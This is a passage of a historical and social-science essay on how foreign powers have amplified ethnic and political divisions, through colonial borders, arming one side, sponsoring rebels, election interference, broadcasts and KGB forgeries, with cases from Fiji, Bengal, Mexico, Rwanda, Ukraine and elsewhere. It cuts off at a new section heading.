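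In April 1987 a coalition that relied mainly on Indian votes won Fiji's election. The new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian, but many indigenous Fijians feared losing control of the government and their land. A month later Sitiveni Rabuka, an officer in the overwhelmingly Fijian army, overthrew him. The constitution of 1990 reserved the office of prime minister and a majority of seats for indigenous Fijians. After a later constitution relaxed these rules, Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indian prime minister in 1999, and a year later gunmen took him hostage in parliament. Many Indians emigrated, and their share of the population fell from nearly half in 1986 to less than two-fifths in 2007.

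Britain clearly created this division, but not to divide and rule. The planters wanted cheap labour, and Gordon's land policy was partly meant to protect Fijians from settlers. It is less clear how much of the later hostility Britain caused. Fijian politicians who lost office in 1987 had their own reasons to present the election result as an Indian takeover, and Fijians from the west had long resented the eastern chiefs who dominated the previous government.

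Mauritius suggests that bringing in labourers does not by itself lead to coups. About two-thirds of its people are of Indian descent, and despite some ethnic riots, no elected government has fallen to a coup since independence. But Mauritius had no indigenous population, so no group could claim the land by right. In Fiji, the colonial government guaranteed the land to indigenous Fijians while encouraging Indians to settle and farm it, which created a lasting source of conflict between them.

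Britain moved settlers into Ulster, in the north of Ireland, and later drew a border around their descendants. From 1609 the Crown granted confiscated Catholic land to Protestants from Scotland and England. When the British government partitioned Ireland in 1920–21, the leaders of Ulster's Protestants asked for only six of the province's nine counties. Protestants made up about two-thirds of the population in those six, but only a narrow majority in all nine. Measured by religion in the 1911 census, polarization was about 0.19Δ in Ireland as a whole. Partition left it at about 0.22Δ in the north and 0.09Δ in the south. The conflict that began in the late 1960s took place mostly in the north, although discrimination and policing there probably mattered more than this modest change in each religion's share of the population.

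### The partition of Bengal

Britain's partition of Bengal in 1905 is better evidence of intent to divide. The province had nearly 80 million people, and officials could reasonably say it was too large for one government. But Herbert Risley, a senior official, wrote in 1904 that "Bengal united is a power", and that one aim of dividing it was to weaken a solid body of opponents. The same year Curzon, the viceroy, toured the east and told Muslims there that a new province would give them a unity they had not had since Muslim rule.

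The new border changed each group's political prospects. Muslims had been about a third of the old province but were nearly three-fifths of the new province of Eastern Bengal and Assam. Bengali-speaking Hindus, who led the nationalist movement, became a minority on both sides, outnumbered by Muslims in the east and by speakers of Hindi and Oriya in the west.

Partition failed to weaken the nationalists. They organized a boycott of British goods, burned foreign cloth, and opened their own schools and factories. Some young men turned to bombings and assassination. On the day partition took effect, the poet Rabindranath Tagore encouraged Hindus and Muslims to tie threads around one another's wrists as a sign of brotherhood. The campaign spread to other parts of India and gave later nationalists a model. In December 1911, King George V announced that Britain would reunite the Bengali-speaking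 districts.

Unlike the French decree in Morocco, the partition of Bengal did not unite the two communities it threatened to separate, Hindus and Muslims. Some Muslims joined the protests, but others expected more government jobs and better schools in a province where they were the majority. Nawab Salimullah of Dacca, a leading Muslim landowner, supported partition and hosted the Muslim League's founding meeting. The boycott of British goods worsened relations, because many peasants in the east were poor Muslims who depended on cheap imported cloth and salt, while many of the landlords and activists who pressed them to give these up were Hindus. In 1907 riots broke out in Comilla and the Mymensingh district.

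Partition therefore amplified the division between Hindus and Muslims in Bengal, partly because of how nationalists responded to it. It is hard to say by how much, because Muslims were also demanding separate electorates in those years. But when Britain reversed the partition in 1911, many Muslim politicians felt betrayed, and some became readier to work with Congress, which helped bring about the Lucknow Pact in 1916.

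In 1947 Bengal split again, and this time many Hindu politicians asked for it. Muslims were by then a little over half of the province's population, and Muslim prime ministers had led its government since 1937. Thousands of people had died in riots in Calcutta in August 1946. In June 1947, provincial legislators from the mainly Hindu districts voted 58 to 21 for partition, while those from the mainly Muslim districts voted to keep Bengal whole.

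## Arming, paying and allying with one side

A foreign power that does not govern a territory can still fight alongside one local group against another, though it cannot redraw the territory's internal borders. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 Spaniards. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. His conquest, which some writers on AI risk treat as a precedent, depended on rivalries that existed long before he arrived.

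### Cortés and the enemies of the Aztecs

Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state about 100 kilometres east of Tenochtitlan. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcaltecs had resisted the Aztec Empire for decades before they gave Cortés food, refuge and tens of thousands of warriors. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner cites evidence from the historian Barry Isaac that the Aztecs were trying to annex Tlaxcala and its allies, and that battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517 caused thousands of casualties, although some historians have described the wars between the two as largely ritual.

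The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards before joining them and, according to Hassig in *Xicotencatl*, were winning. They had killed more than 45 Spaniards, and only about 250 remained, many of them wounded. But Tlaxcala's own losses were heavy, and its rulers had seen that Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could break a line of infantry. Mesoamerican armies rarely managed to break through each other's lines because they had similar weapons. With a few Spaniards to open gaps in an enemy line, Tlaxcala's large army could pour through.

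The Tlaxcaltecs were also divided among themselves. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, two of which competed to lead it. Xicotencatl the Younger, whose province controlled the army, wanted to keep fighting. Maxixcatl, who ruled the province with the main market, wanted an alliance. Hassig argues that each man would probably have opposed whatever the other proposed. When the council ordered a halt, Xicotencatl refused, but the commander of Maxixcatl's troops withdrew them and left him with too few men to continue.

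Soon afterwards the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a nearby city. They said they had discovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig doubts that such an army could have arrived in time, and notes that Cholula had switched its alliance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs only a year or two earlier. Cholula also wasn't on the way to Tenochtitlan. Hassig therefore suspects that the Tlaxcaltecs sent Cortés there to test his loyalty and install friendlier rulers. This is partly a guess based on who benefited, since the only first-hand accounts are Spanish and were mostly written years later.

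The Spaniards changed who could win these rivalries, though they did not create any of them. They brought new weapons, built ships to control the lake around Tenochtitlan, and gave the Aztecs' scattered enemies an army to join. In Texcoco, a city allied with the Aztecs, a prince named Ixtlilxochitl joined the Spaniards against the king, Coanacoch. The Spaniards also brought smallpox, which killed Maxixcatl and the Aztec king Cuitlahuac in 1520.

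Tlaxcala's leaders expected to gain from an Aztec defeat. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the cities they conquered and left local rulers in place. Before the final campaign, Tlaxcala demanded lordship over Cholula and two other neighbours. Spain instead governed its empire much more directly, although Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. Hassig points out that people at the time fought for the interests of Tlaxcala, Texcoco or some other state, not for "Indian" interests. The conquest created the division between Spaniards and Indians, so that division cannot explain how Cortés won.

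### Pizarro and the Inca succession

The Incas were fighting a civil war when Francisco Pizarro reached them in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Their ruler Huayna Capac had died around 1525, and two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought over the throne. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas* attributes Huayna Capac's death to a disease that Europeans had brought to the Americas, though some historians doubt this. If a European disease did kill him, Europeans unintentionally helped to cause the war before Pizarro arrived.

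Huáscar had also made enemies on his own. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he dismissed a palace guard led by Inca nobles and replaced it with troops from two northern peoples, the Cañari and the Chachapoya. The Cañari captured Atahualpa for him, but Atahualpa escaped and destroyed their city. So when Pizarro arrived, nobles in Cuzco, the capital, were already angry, and the Cañari had good reason to hate Atahualpa.

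EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* describes how Pizarro seized Atahualpa in a surprise attack at Cajamarca, took a huge ransom and executed him anyway. Many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed the Spaniards to Cuzco, and Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac, agreed to rule under them. In 1536 he rebelled and besieged the city, but the Cañari stayed with the Spaniards and helped defend it. Spanish abuse had united many Incas against the Spaniards, but not the peoples the Incas had conquered.

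### The slave trade

Cortés and Pizarro found groups already at war with each other. European slave merchants in Africa kept rewarding violence, which could turn people against neighbours with whom they had no quarrel. According to figures in *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa’s Slave Trades* (Nunn, 2011), the transatlantic trade took about 12.7 million people from Africa.

Slave merchants needed local partners. Naked Capitalism's *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2017) describes how King Afonso of Kongo complained in 1514 that Portuguese merchants were working with his own nobles to enslave his subjects illegally. In 1526 he asked Portugal to remove the merchants, without success. Kongo later collapsed in a civil war from 1665 to 1709, but so much else happened in between that the slave trade can hardly be the only cause.

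At first, most captives came from wars and large raids. These made everyone less safe, and people could protect themselves by capturing others and trading them for guns. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Freetown how they had been enslaved. Just over 40% said they had been kidnapped, and just under 25% said they had been taken in war. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20%, and courts had condemned 16%, sometimes on charges such as witchcraft. Belonging to a group clearly did not protect people from everyone in it, though Tikumah may be right that rulers rarely enslaved members of their own tribe.

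Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, tested whether this experience had left lasting mistrust. They used a 2005 survey in which more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries rated their trust in others from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). They estimated how many people slave traders had taken from each respondent's ethnic group, relative to the group's land area. The table shows the change in trust when a logarithmic measure of slave exports is about one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between groups. The estimates compare people within the same country and adjust for age, education, occupation, religion and other factors.

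| Trust in | Change on the 0–3 scale |
|---|---|
| Neighbours | −0.16 |
| Own ethnic group | −0.14 |
| Relatives | −0.13 |
| Local council | −0.11 |
| Other ethnic groups | −0.10 |

Slave traders might have bought more people from groups that already trusted one another less. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore also estimated the slave trade's effect on trust using only the differences in slave exports predicted by a group's distance from the coast, and got similar results. This method assumes that distance from the coast affected trust only through the slave trade. To check this, they looked at Asia and Europe, where there was no comparable trade, and found no significant relationship between trust and distance from the coast.

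They also separated the history of people's ancestors from the history of the places where those people now lived. Someone from a heavily raided group who moves to a region that traders left alone keeps their upbringing but leaves behind the courts and officials of their old home. The ancestors' history mattered at least twice as much as the place's, which suggests that families passed down much of the mistrust.

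These checks make it likely that the effect is real, but it may not hold everywhere. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen find that the relationship comes from ethnic groups near the old trans-Saharan trade route, and mostly from areas well suited to the tsetse fly, which spreads disease to people and cattle. The effect is also modest, about a sixth of a point on a three-point scale.

The slave trade's estimated effects on trust in relatives and in members of one's own ethnic group are at least as large as its estimated effect on trust in other groups, so it seems to have damaged trust in general. Such damage can make a society easier to exploit, but it doesn't by itself create a social division, which requires people who trust one another enough to act as a group.

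Whatley and Gillezeau (2011), in *The Impact of the Transatlantic Slave Trade on Ethnic Stratification in Africa*, found that areas that exported more slaves have more ethnic diversity today, and that this relationship holds under different ways of drawing ethnic boundaries. They concluded that the trade was a cause after using an instrument, a factor that predicts slave exports but should not affect diversity in other ways. Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa’s Slave Trades* (2008) also links the trade to ethnic fractionalization and the collapse of states. *The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade and Local Political Fragmentation in Africa* finds that groups with higher slave exports had more politically fragmented villages and towns.

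A likely reason is that raiding made it dangerous to join a larger community whose leaders might sell their subjects. If so, outside demand for captives kept apart some groups that would otherwise have merged, and may have created new ones. This would have raised fractionalization but not necessarily polarization. The merchants wanted captives regardless of the effect on African societies, and these effects took centuries.

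### A rebellion with a foreign sponsor

Foreign governments have more often supported one side of a dispute in the hope that it would rebel or win. Sambanis and colleagues model how such support can lead to war. In their model, a government represents group A, and group B decides whether to accept its rule or fight for independence. Each side may have a foreign sponsor.

The two groups are competing for income worth Y, such as oil revenue. Under the government's rule, A takes a share γ and B gets the rest. Members of B also bear the alienation of being ruled by A, which costs them (1−α)Δ, where α is again A's share of the population and Δ the distance between the groups. If B accepts the government's rule, its payoff is

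(1−γ)Y − (1−α)Δ

If B fights and wins, it gets all of Y, escapes the government's rule and receives S, the aid that its sponsor has promised an independent state. If it loses, it gets no income and remains under the government. With a chance p of winning and war costs of C, its expected payoff is

p(Y + S) − (1−p)(1−α)Δ − C

Suppose that Y is 100, and that the government's group takes 60% of the income and makes up 60% of the population. The rebels have a 30% chance of winning, and war would cost them 20, including the cost of arming. To keep the example simple, both sides' arms are fixed and the government cannot offer a settlement. Accepting its rule is then worth 40 − 0.4Δ to the rebels, while war is worth 10 + 0.3S − 0.28Δ. They prefer war when

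0.3S + 0.12Δ > 30

| Distance (Δ) | Sponsor's promise (S) | 0.3S + 0.12Δ | Do the rebels prefer war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 | No |
| 0 | 80 | 24 | No |
| 100 | 80 | 36 | Yes |
| 0 | 110 | 33 | Yes |

A distance of 100 between the groups and a promised subsidy of 80 are enough to cause a war together, but not separately. A promise above 100 can cause one even if the groups feel no distance. Sambanis and colleagues write in their summary that intervention is not enough for war without polarization, but in their own equations a large enough subsidy can cause a war by itself.

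An outside sponsor therefore doesn't need existing hostility to start a war, but hostility greatly reduces how much it has to promise. At a distance of 100, the sponsor has to promise only a little over 60. At a distance of zero, it has to promise more than all the income in dispute. In either case, it needs a group that can organize, fight and collect the reward. The model assumes that such a group exists, so it can't be used to determine whether a sponsor could create one.

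A settlement might still prevent the war. In the full model, the government can offer B a larger share of the income after both sides arm. Suppose distance is 100 and the promise is 80. If each side's whole cost of 20 comes from the fighting itself, the government can offer the rebels 46 instead of 40. The rebels would then do as well as by fighting, and the government would keep 54, more than the 50 it could expect from war. But if each side has already spent half of that cost on weapons, peace would save only the other half. The rebels would then demand 56, and the government would rather fight.

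Sambanis and colleagues add that preparing for war changes how the groups see each other. They write the distance as

Δ = Δ′ + δ(mₐ + m_b)

where Δ′ is the original distance, mₐ and m_b are the two sides' military efforts, and δ is how strongly arming drives them apart. In the example, a promise of 80 and a distance of 40 give 28.8, just too little for war. If both sides begin to arm and this raises the distance to 60, the total is 31.2 and the rebels prefer to fight. A sponsor could start this process merely by making the rebels expect support. However, if both sides foresee it, they may hold back from arming.

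Arming the government can have the same effect, because its weapons also make the other group feel threatened. Whether this makes war more likely depends on how much the weapons deter the rebels.

### Ukraine after 2013

Sambanis and colleagues apply their model to Ukraine, where regional differences in language, history and attitudes to Russia had long influenced elections without leading to war. In 2013 President Viktor Yanukovych was considering a trade agreement with the European Union, while Russia pressed him to join its customs union. His supporters lived mainly in the south and east, where much industry depended on trade with Russia. In November he rejected the EU agreement and accepted a Russian offer that included $15 billion in aid.

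Russia supported Yanukovych to strengthen him, but according to this account its support provoked his opponents by making the government seem to belong to one part of the country. His opponents also hoped for Western support if they removed him. Mass protests brought him down in February 2014, and many people in the east then felt that the new government was not theirs.

Russia then annexed Crimea and supported separatists in the Donbas, an industrial region in eastern Ukraine. In April, Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, seized government buildings in Sloviansk with volunteers from Crimea. He later said the local organizers were convinced Russia would help if their rebellion grew. Sambanis and colleagues think a war would have been very unlikely without foreign involvement.

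That seems right, but the case fits their model less well than they suggest. In the model a local group decides whether to rebel, whereas a Russian led the attack at Sloviansk. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had effective control over the separatist areas from May 2014. In *The Costs of a “New Cold War” Are Higher Than You Think*, a summary of their work, Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth (2020) acknowledge that even calling the conflict a civil war is controversial. They also count the EU's trade offer as an intervention, though it did not arm anyone.

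Russia amplified a division that was already political, but it also provoked a backlash. Surveys found that people in western and central Ukraine became more attached to their country and more alienated from Russia. Telephone polls suggested that opinion in the Donbas moved the other way. Together, these changes could have widened the gap between the Donbas and the rest of Ukraine while bringing other Ukrainians closer together.

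### Is polarization more dangerous when great powers compete?

If foreign sponsors matter as much as the model suggests, polarized countries should have been at greater risk of civil war during the Cold War, when the superpowers and their allies often backed opposite sides. A 2005 study by José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol had found more civil war in countries with a few large ethnic groups. Sambanis and colleagues used its data to test whether this relationship was the same before and after the Cold War ended.

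They report that the link between polarization and civil war holds only for the Cold War. In their estimates for 1960 to 1999, a rise in polarization equal to half the index's range multiplied the odds of civil war by about 4.3 during the Cold War and 1.8 afterwards. When they extended the data to 2015, the figures were about 5.3 and 2.0. In a 2017 draft, Sambanis and colleagues report a similar pattern when they repeat the study by Esteban and colleagues.

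The estimates support the claim that polarization mattered more during the Cold War, but they do not show that it mattered only then. The later odds ratios are not significantly different from 1, but the margin of error for the 1.8 runs from about 0.6 to 5.7, so polarization may still have mattered a good deal afterward. Foreign sponsorship is a plausible reason for the difference, but the Cold War period also differed in other ways, and the study does not measure sponsorship in each country.

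Sambanis and colleagues tested this more directly by studying foreign troops in small armed conflicts. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that the odds of an ethnic conflict becoming a civil war were about four times as high with foreign troops on the rebels' side, and about a third as high with troops on the government's side. The second result counts against the worry that helping a government usually backfires, at least once fighting has begun. But foreign governments may send troops to rebels they already expect to fight a larger war.

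Abu Bader and Ianchovichina (2017), in *Polarization, Foreign Military Intervention, and Civil Conflict*, found that the type of division matters too. Ethnic polarization predicted civil war worldwide. In the Middle East and North Africa, religious polarization was also associated with severe conflict where foreign armies had taken sides. They found no such association in other regions, or where the foreign missions were neutral or humanitarian.

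Lebanon is one of their examples. The Palestine Liberation Organization moved there after Jordan expelled it in 1970, and upset the balance between the country's religious communities. Foreign powers intervened on behalf of different communities, and each intervention gave the other communities more reason to seek protection. Lebanon already divided political power by religion, so outsiders amplified this division and helped make it deadly.

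### Taking sides in elections

Foreign powers also support parties with money, threats and promises of aid. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) helped one side. He estimated that this help raised the favoured side's vote by about 3 percentage points on average. In Italy in 1948, the United States secretly funded the Christian Democrats and threatened to withhold aid if the Communists won, while the Soviet Union funded the Communists. Catholics and Communists were already bitter opponents, and both parties had large followings of their own.

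Foreign governments have good reason to intervene in countries that are already divided. *Why Do States Intervene in the Elections of Others?* (Bubeck et al., 2020) argues that outsiders intervene when the government and opposition differ sharply over relations with them. If both parties would follow the same policy towards Russia, for example, Russia gains little by helping either. Simple comparisons between countries therefore run into the selection problem, because countries that attract intervention may have been more divided beforehand.

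In *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections* (2012), Daniel Corstange and Nikolay Marinov avoided this problem with a survey experiment conducted after Lebanon's 2009 election. A pro-Western coalition had defeated one that included Hezbollah, an ally of Iran. The researchers randomly varied whether respondents heard about foreign powers supporting a side or a fair election. Hearing that the United States had taken sides made the two coalitions' supporters disagree more about how close Lebanon's relations with the United States should be.

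This result concerns respondents' views of the United States, and they might have disagreed more about it without becoming more hostile to each other. During the campaign just before the survey, the American vice-president, Joe Biden, had also visited Beirut and linked future aid to the make-up of the next government. A reminder in the survey may therefore have had less effect than the original news.

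## Broadcasts, forgeries and staged provocations

Weapons and money give people new ways to pursue a quarrel, but a foreign power that can offer only messages has to change what people want, believe or fear. Germany tried this on a huge scale at the start of the First World War.

### The call to jihad in 1914

Britain, France and Russia ruled well over 100 million Muslims in 1914. Max von Oppenheim, a German archaeologist and diplomat, advised his government that many of them would rebel if the Ottoman sultan told them to, because the sultan was also caliph and claimed to lead the world's Muslims. The Ottomans joined the war on Germany's side, and in November they proclaimed a jihad against Germany's enemies. Oppenheim's bureau in Berlin produced pamphlets in many languages. The German army put Muslim prisoners of war in a special camp with a mosque and gave them a newspaper called *El Dschihad*.

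No general uprising followed. Hundreds of thousands of Muslims from India and North Africa fought for Britain and France, some of them against Ottoman troops. Indian Muslim soldiers did mutiny in Singapore in February 1915, partly because they feared having to fight the Ottomans. The Sanusis, a religious order in Libya, attacked British-held Egypt later that year. But they had already been fighting Italy for years, and had Ottoman officers and German weapons as well as the sultan's message. In 1916 Hussein, the emir of Mecca, rebelled against the sultan with British support.

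Germany was right that Muslims abroad cared about the caliph. After the war Ali, who later spoke at the Round Table Conference, helped lead a mass campaign in India to preserve the caliphate. But joining a campaign is much safer than mutinying in wartime. Muslim leaders who had done well under British rule, such as the Aga Khan, also told their followers to stay loyal. And it was hard to present the war as one of Muslims against Christians when the sultan's main allies, Germany and Austria-Hungary, were Christian powers.

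Historians disagree about how far the jihad was Germany's idea, since the Ottoman government had its own reasons for proclaiming it. Either way, a respected religious authority appealed to an identity that people already had, and few of them acted on the appeal.

### Serbian radio in Croatia

Voting for an extreme party takes much less commitment than joining a mutiny, and foreign broadcasts have had measurable effects on votes. In one of the clearest cases, Serbian radio influenced Croatian voters by accident. Serbs and Croats fought a war from 1991 to 1995, after Croatia left Yugoslavia. In the following decade, Serbian public radio still had a nationalist slant, and its signal reached parts of eastern Croatia. Croats can understand spoken Serbian, and many tuned in for music from the Yugoslav years. The stations were broadcasting to Serbs in Serbia and had little reason to care what Croats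 thought.

For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable radio to 139 Croatian villages near the border and picked up Serbian public radio in 16 of them. Reception was not related to a village's distance from Serbia, its experience of the war or the size of its Serb minority. In the 2007 election, extreme nationalist Croatian parties, whose vote share averaged about 7%, won about 2.3 percentage points more in villages with reception. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was also more common in those villages.

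Villages that received Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, did not vote differently, which makes it less likely that villages with good reception were more nationalist for some other reason. The researchers also ran an experiment with 80 Croatian students in Vukovar, a town that Serb forces had besieged and captured in 1991. Students who heard clips of Serbian public radio mixed in with Croatian radio became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio. Clips from a more neutral Serbian station had a smaller effect, so the content mattered as well as the reminder that Serbs lived nearby.

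To see how persuasive the radio was, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated what share of its listeners changed their vote:

(0.0226 × 0.562) / (0.313 × 0.943) ≈ 0.043

Radio reception raised the extreme parties' vote share by 2.26 percentage points. Turnout was 56.2%, so about 1.3% of eligible voters switched to those parties. Reception also raised the share of people who listened by 31.3 percentage points, and 94.3% of voters would not have chosen an extreme party without the radio. The additional listeners who could have switched were therefore about 29.5% of eligible voters. Dividing 1.3% by 29.5% gives about one in 23 of these listeners who changed their vote. This is a rough estimate, because the listening figure comes from a street survey of 70 people in nine villages.

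The radio amplified a division that had recently led to war. The effect was smaller in villages that had played an important part in the fighting, perhaps because people there didn't need reminding of it. The radio may also have pushed Croats further apart. The moderate nationalist party lost votes where people could hear the radio, and in some estimates the Social Democrats, who were friendlier to Serbia, gained votes.

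But Croats became more hostile to Serbs because they were listening to real Serbian nationalists. A foreign government that wanted to set two other groups against each other could not get this effect by broadcasting in its own name. It would have to find real extremists in one group and make sure the other group heard them, or impersonate such extremists.

### Russian television in Ukraine

Russia's broadcasts to Ukraine had a clearer political purpose. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections. Because of the terrain, Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not their neighbours. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared how the two groups of settlements voted and surveyed residents.

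On average, Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. It had the most effect on people who had already supported such candidates. People with strong pro-Western views either did not respond or moved further away from Russia. The survey suggests that the broadcasts changed some viewers' minds and did not merely persuade Russia's existing supporters to vote. Peisakhin and Rozenas conclude that biased media can further polarize an already polarized society.

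On average, the programmes helped Russia, partly because the border area had a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates. They would probably have helped it less in the rest of the country. openDemocracy reports a survey in which 62% of people in the eastern regions of Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv trusted Russia's Channel One at least somewhat, compared with 30% of adults across Ukraine, excluding Crimea.

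Germany in the 1930s shows a similar pattern. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. These results fit the idea that political messages need a receptive audience, and suggest that a broadcaster who misjudges an audience can unite it against the message.

### Two Rwandan stations

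Broadcasters inside a country can have more influence than foreign ones, particularly when the government supports them. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that urged Rwandans to kill Tutsis in 1994, had close ties to the Hutu extremists who took over the government that April. It told listeners that Tutsis threatened their lives and made clear that the authorities would not punish the killers.

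*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much the radio station RTLM's calls for killing increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some places, so Yanagizawa-Drott calculated which villages could receive the station and compared how many people were later prosecuted for taking part. He attributes about 51,000 of roughly 509,000 prosecutions, or 10%, to RTLM. Another station that did not call for killing had no such effect.

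Much of the influence seems to have spread by word of mouth. He estimates that RTLM drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could receive its broadcasts, and another 16,000 through its effects on neighbouring villages. The remaining 29,000 or so took part in less organized attacks, for which he found no spread between villages.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of households, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, markets and other people's houses, and farmers probably carried radios up to their fields, where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on a roof with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had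 heard.

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps predict how many of its people took part. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% of the time without it.

The first objection could mean that the 10% estimate is too low. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, comparing villages would tend to understate its influence. The prediction test is demanding, because participation varied between villages for many other reasons. But other evidence suggests that RTLM mattered less than is often believed. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them. He also points out that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. RTLM probably increased participation, but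 the figure of 10% is far from certain.

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of what a foreign station could do. RTLM spoke for people who controlled the army, the militias and the courts. A foreign broadcaster could repeat RTLM's insults but could not credibly promise that killers would go unpunished.

Radio can also make a division less salient. After the genocide, Rwanda's new government used Radio Rwanda to promote a single national identity. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, studied 438 people in 52 villages, in some of which hills blocked the station's signal. Participants saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each with a neutral statement, and later tried to remember who had said what. People who think in ethnic terms are more likely to mix up two Hutus than a Hutu and a Tutsi. Overall, 86% of participants showed this pattern, but those in villages with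 reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to show it.

People in villages with reception were also about 16 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other ethnic group as a partner for a shared task. Since Rwandans can go to prison for expressing ethnic prejudice, some might have been hiding theirs. Blouin and Mukand therefore had people play a game in which they entrusted money to a partner, either publicly or privately. In villages without reception, people offered over 25% more in public than in private, which suggests that some of their generosity was for show. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same.

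The government was also rewriting textbooks, banning public talk of ethnicity and requiring people to work together on community projects. These policies applied in all the villages, so they don't explain the difference between villages with radio reception and those without. But the radio might have had less effect without them, and a foreign station would not have had such policies to reinforce its broadcasts.

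### Forged letters and the AIDS rumour

During the Cold War the Soviet Union often tried to influence events abroad through forgeries, planted stories and other secret operations, which its intelligence officers called "active measures". Thomas Rid, who wrote the history *Active Measures* (2020), told the US Senate in 2017 that such operations "drive wedges into pre-existing cracks".

In the summer of 1984, when the Soviet Union boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics, Olympic committees in Africa and Asia received letters signed in the name of the Ku Klux Klan, with racist threats against their athletes. The US attorney general, William French Smith, said that the KGB had forged the letters, citing an analysis of the language and other evidence. The Soviet government denied it, but the historian Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, later also attributed the letters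 to the KGB, so the attribution is fairly secure. No country is known to have stayed away because of the letters.

The Klan had a long history of violence, so threats forged in its name were believable. But the forgers sent them to foreign sports officials, which could damage America's reputation without making Black and white Americans more hostile to each other. A 1971 plan came closer to an attempt to divide Americans. According to Mitrokhin's notes, the KGB proposed setting off a bomb in a Black neighbourhood of New York and blaming the Jewish Defense League, a militant Jewish group. The notes do not show whether anyone tried to carry out the plan.

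The AIDS rumour was more successful. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, published an anonymous letter claiming that American military scientists had created the disease. The Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story in October 1985 and cited *Patriot* as evidence, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

In a September 1985 document, the KGB told Bulgarian intelligence about its AIDS disinformation campaign and said that the goal was to "create a favorable opinion for us abroad". The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* calls this document the earliest conclusive evidence of the KGB's involvement. The KGB had probably begun the campaign in 1983, but researchers have never had access to its foreign intelligence archive. East German intelligence helped, but the historian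 Douglas Selvage finds that its role in 1985 and 1986 was limited. One of its tasks was to keep watch on Jakob Segal, an East German scientist who was spreading his own version of the theory.

People had their own reasons to believe the story. Many Africans resented the suggestion that AIDS had come from Africa, and the KGB offered them a different explanation. In the United States, government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972 in the Tuskegee study. Some Americans suspected a government plot behind AIDS without prompting from Moscow.

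The suspicion that HIV was man-made long outlasted the Soviet Union. In a survey of 500 Black Americans that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published in 2005, nearly half agreed with it. Nobody knows how many of them would have believed it without the KGB's campaign. The campaign probably amplified Black Americans' distrust of their government, which was already political and had good historical grounds. There is little sign that it made them more hostile to their white neighbours.

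### Swastikas in West Germany

Another way to impersonate an extremist is to leave a symbol on a wall. Jones (2019) recounts in *Antisemitism Is a Barometer of Democracy* that two men vandalized a synagogue in Cologne on Christmas Day 1959. Both belonged to a far-right party. Similar vandalism soon spread across West Germany and to other countries, and by late January the West German government had counted 470 incidents.

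Several writers have blamed the KGB, mainly on the word of defectors. Weiss (2017) retells a story from the journalist John Barron's book on the KGB, in which Ivan Agayants, who ran the agency's disinformation department, sent a team to a village about 50 miles from Moscow to paint swastikas and kick over tombstones at night. Most villagers were disturbed or frightened, but according to Barron a few began committing anti-Jewish acts themselves. Agayants supposedly concluded that a small number of agents could start a much larger wave of such acts. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB officer in New York, later wrote that his station had paid people to paint swastikas on American synagogues.

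These accounts make it likely that the KGB staged some antisemitic vandalism, but they don't prove that it ordered the attack in Cologne. Most of the people the West German police caught seem to have been local imitators, many of them drunk or very young, and few gave a political motive. Even if Soviet agents started the wave, they exploited antisemitism that already existed in a country Hitler had ruled 15 years earlier, and the vandalism spread because news reports reached people who were willing to copy it.

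The vandalism embarrassed West Germany abroad, which was probably the main purpose of any Soviet involvement. At home it provoked a backlash. Parliament passed a law against inciting hatred in 1960, and the authorities pressed schools to teach more about the Nazi period.

### Stars of David and pigs' heads in Paris

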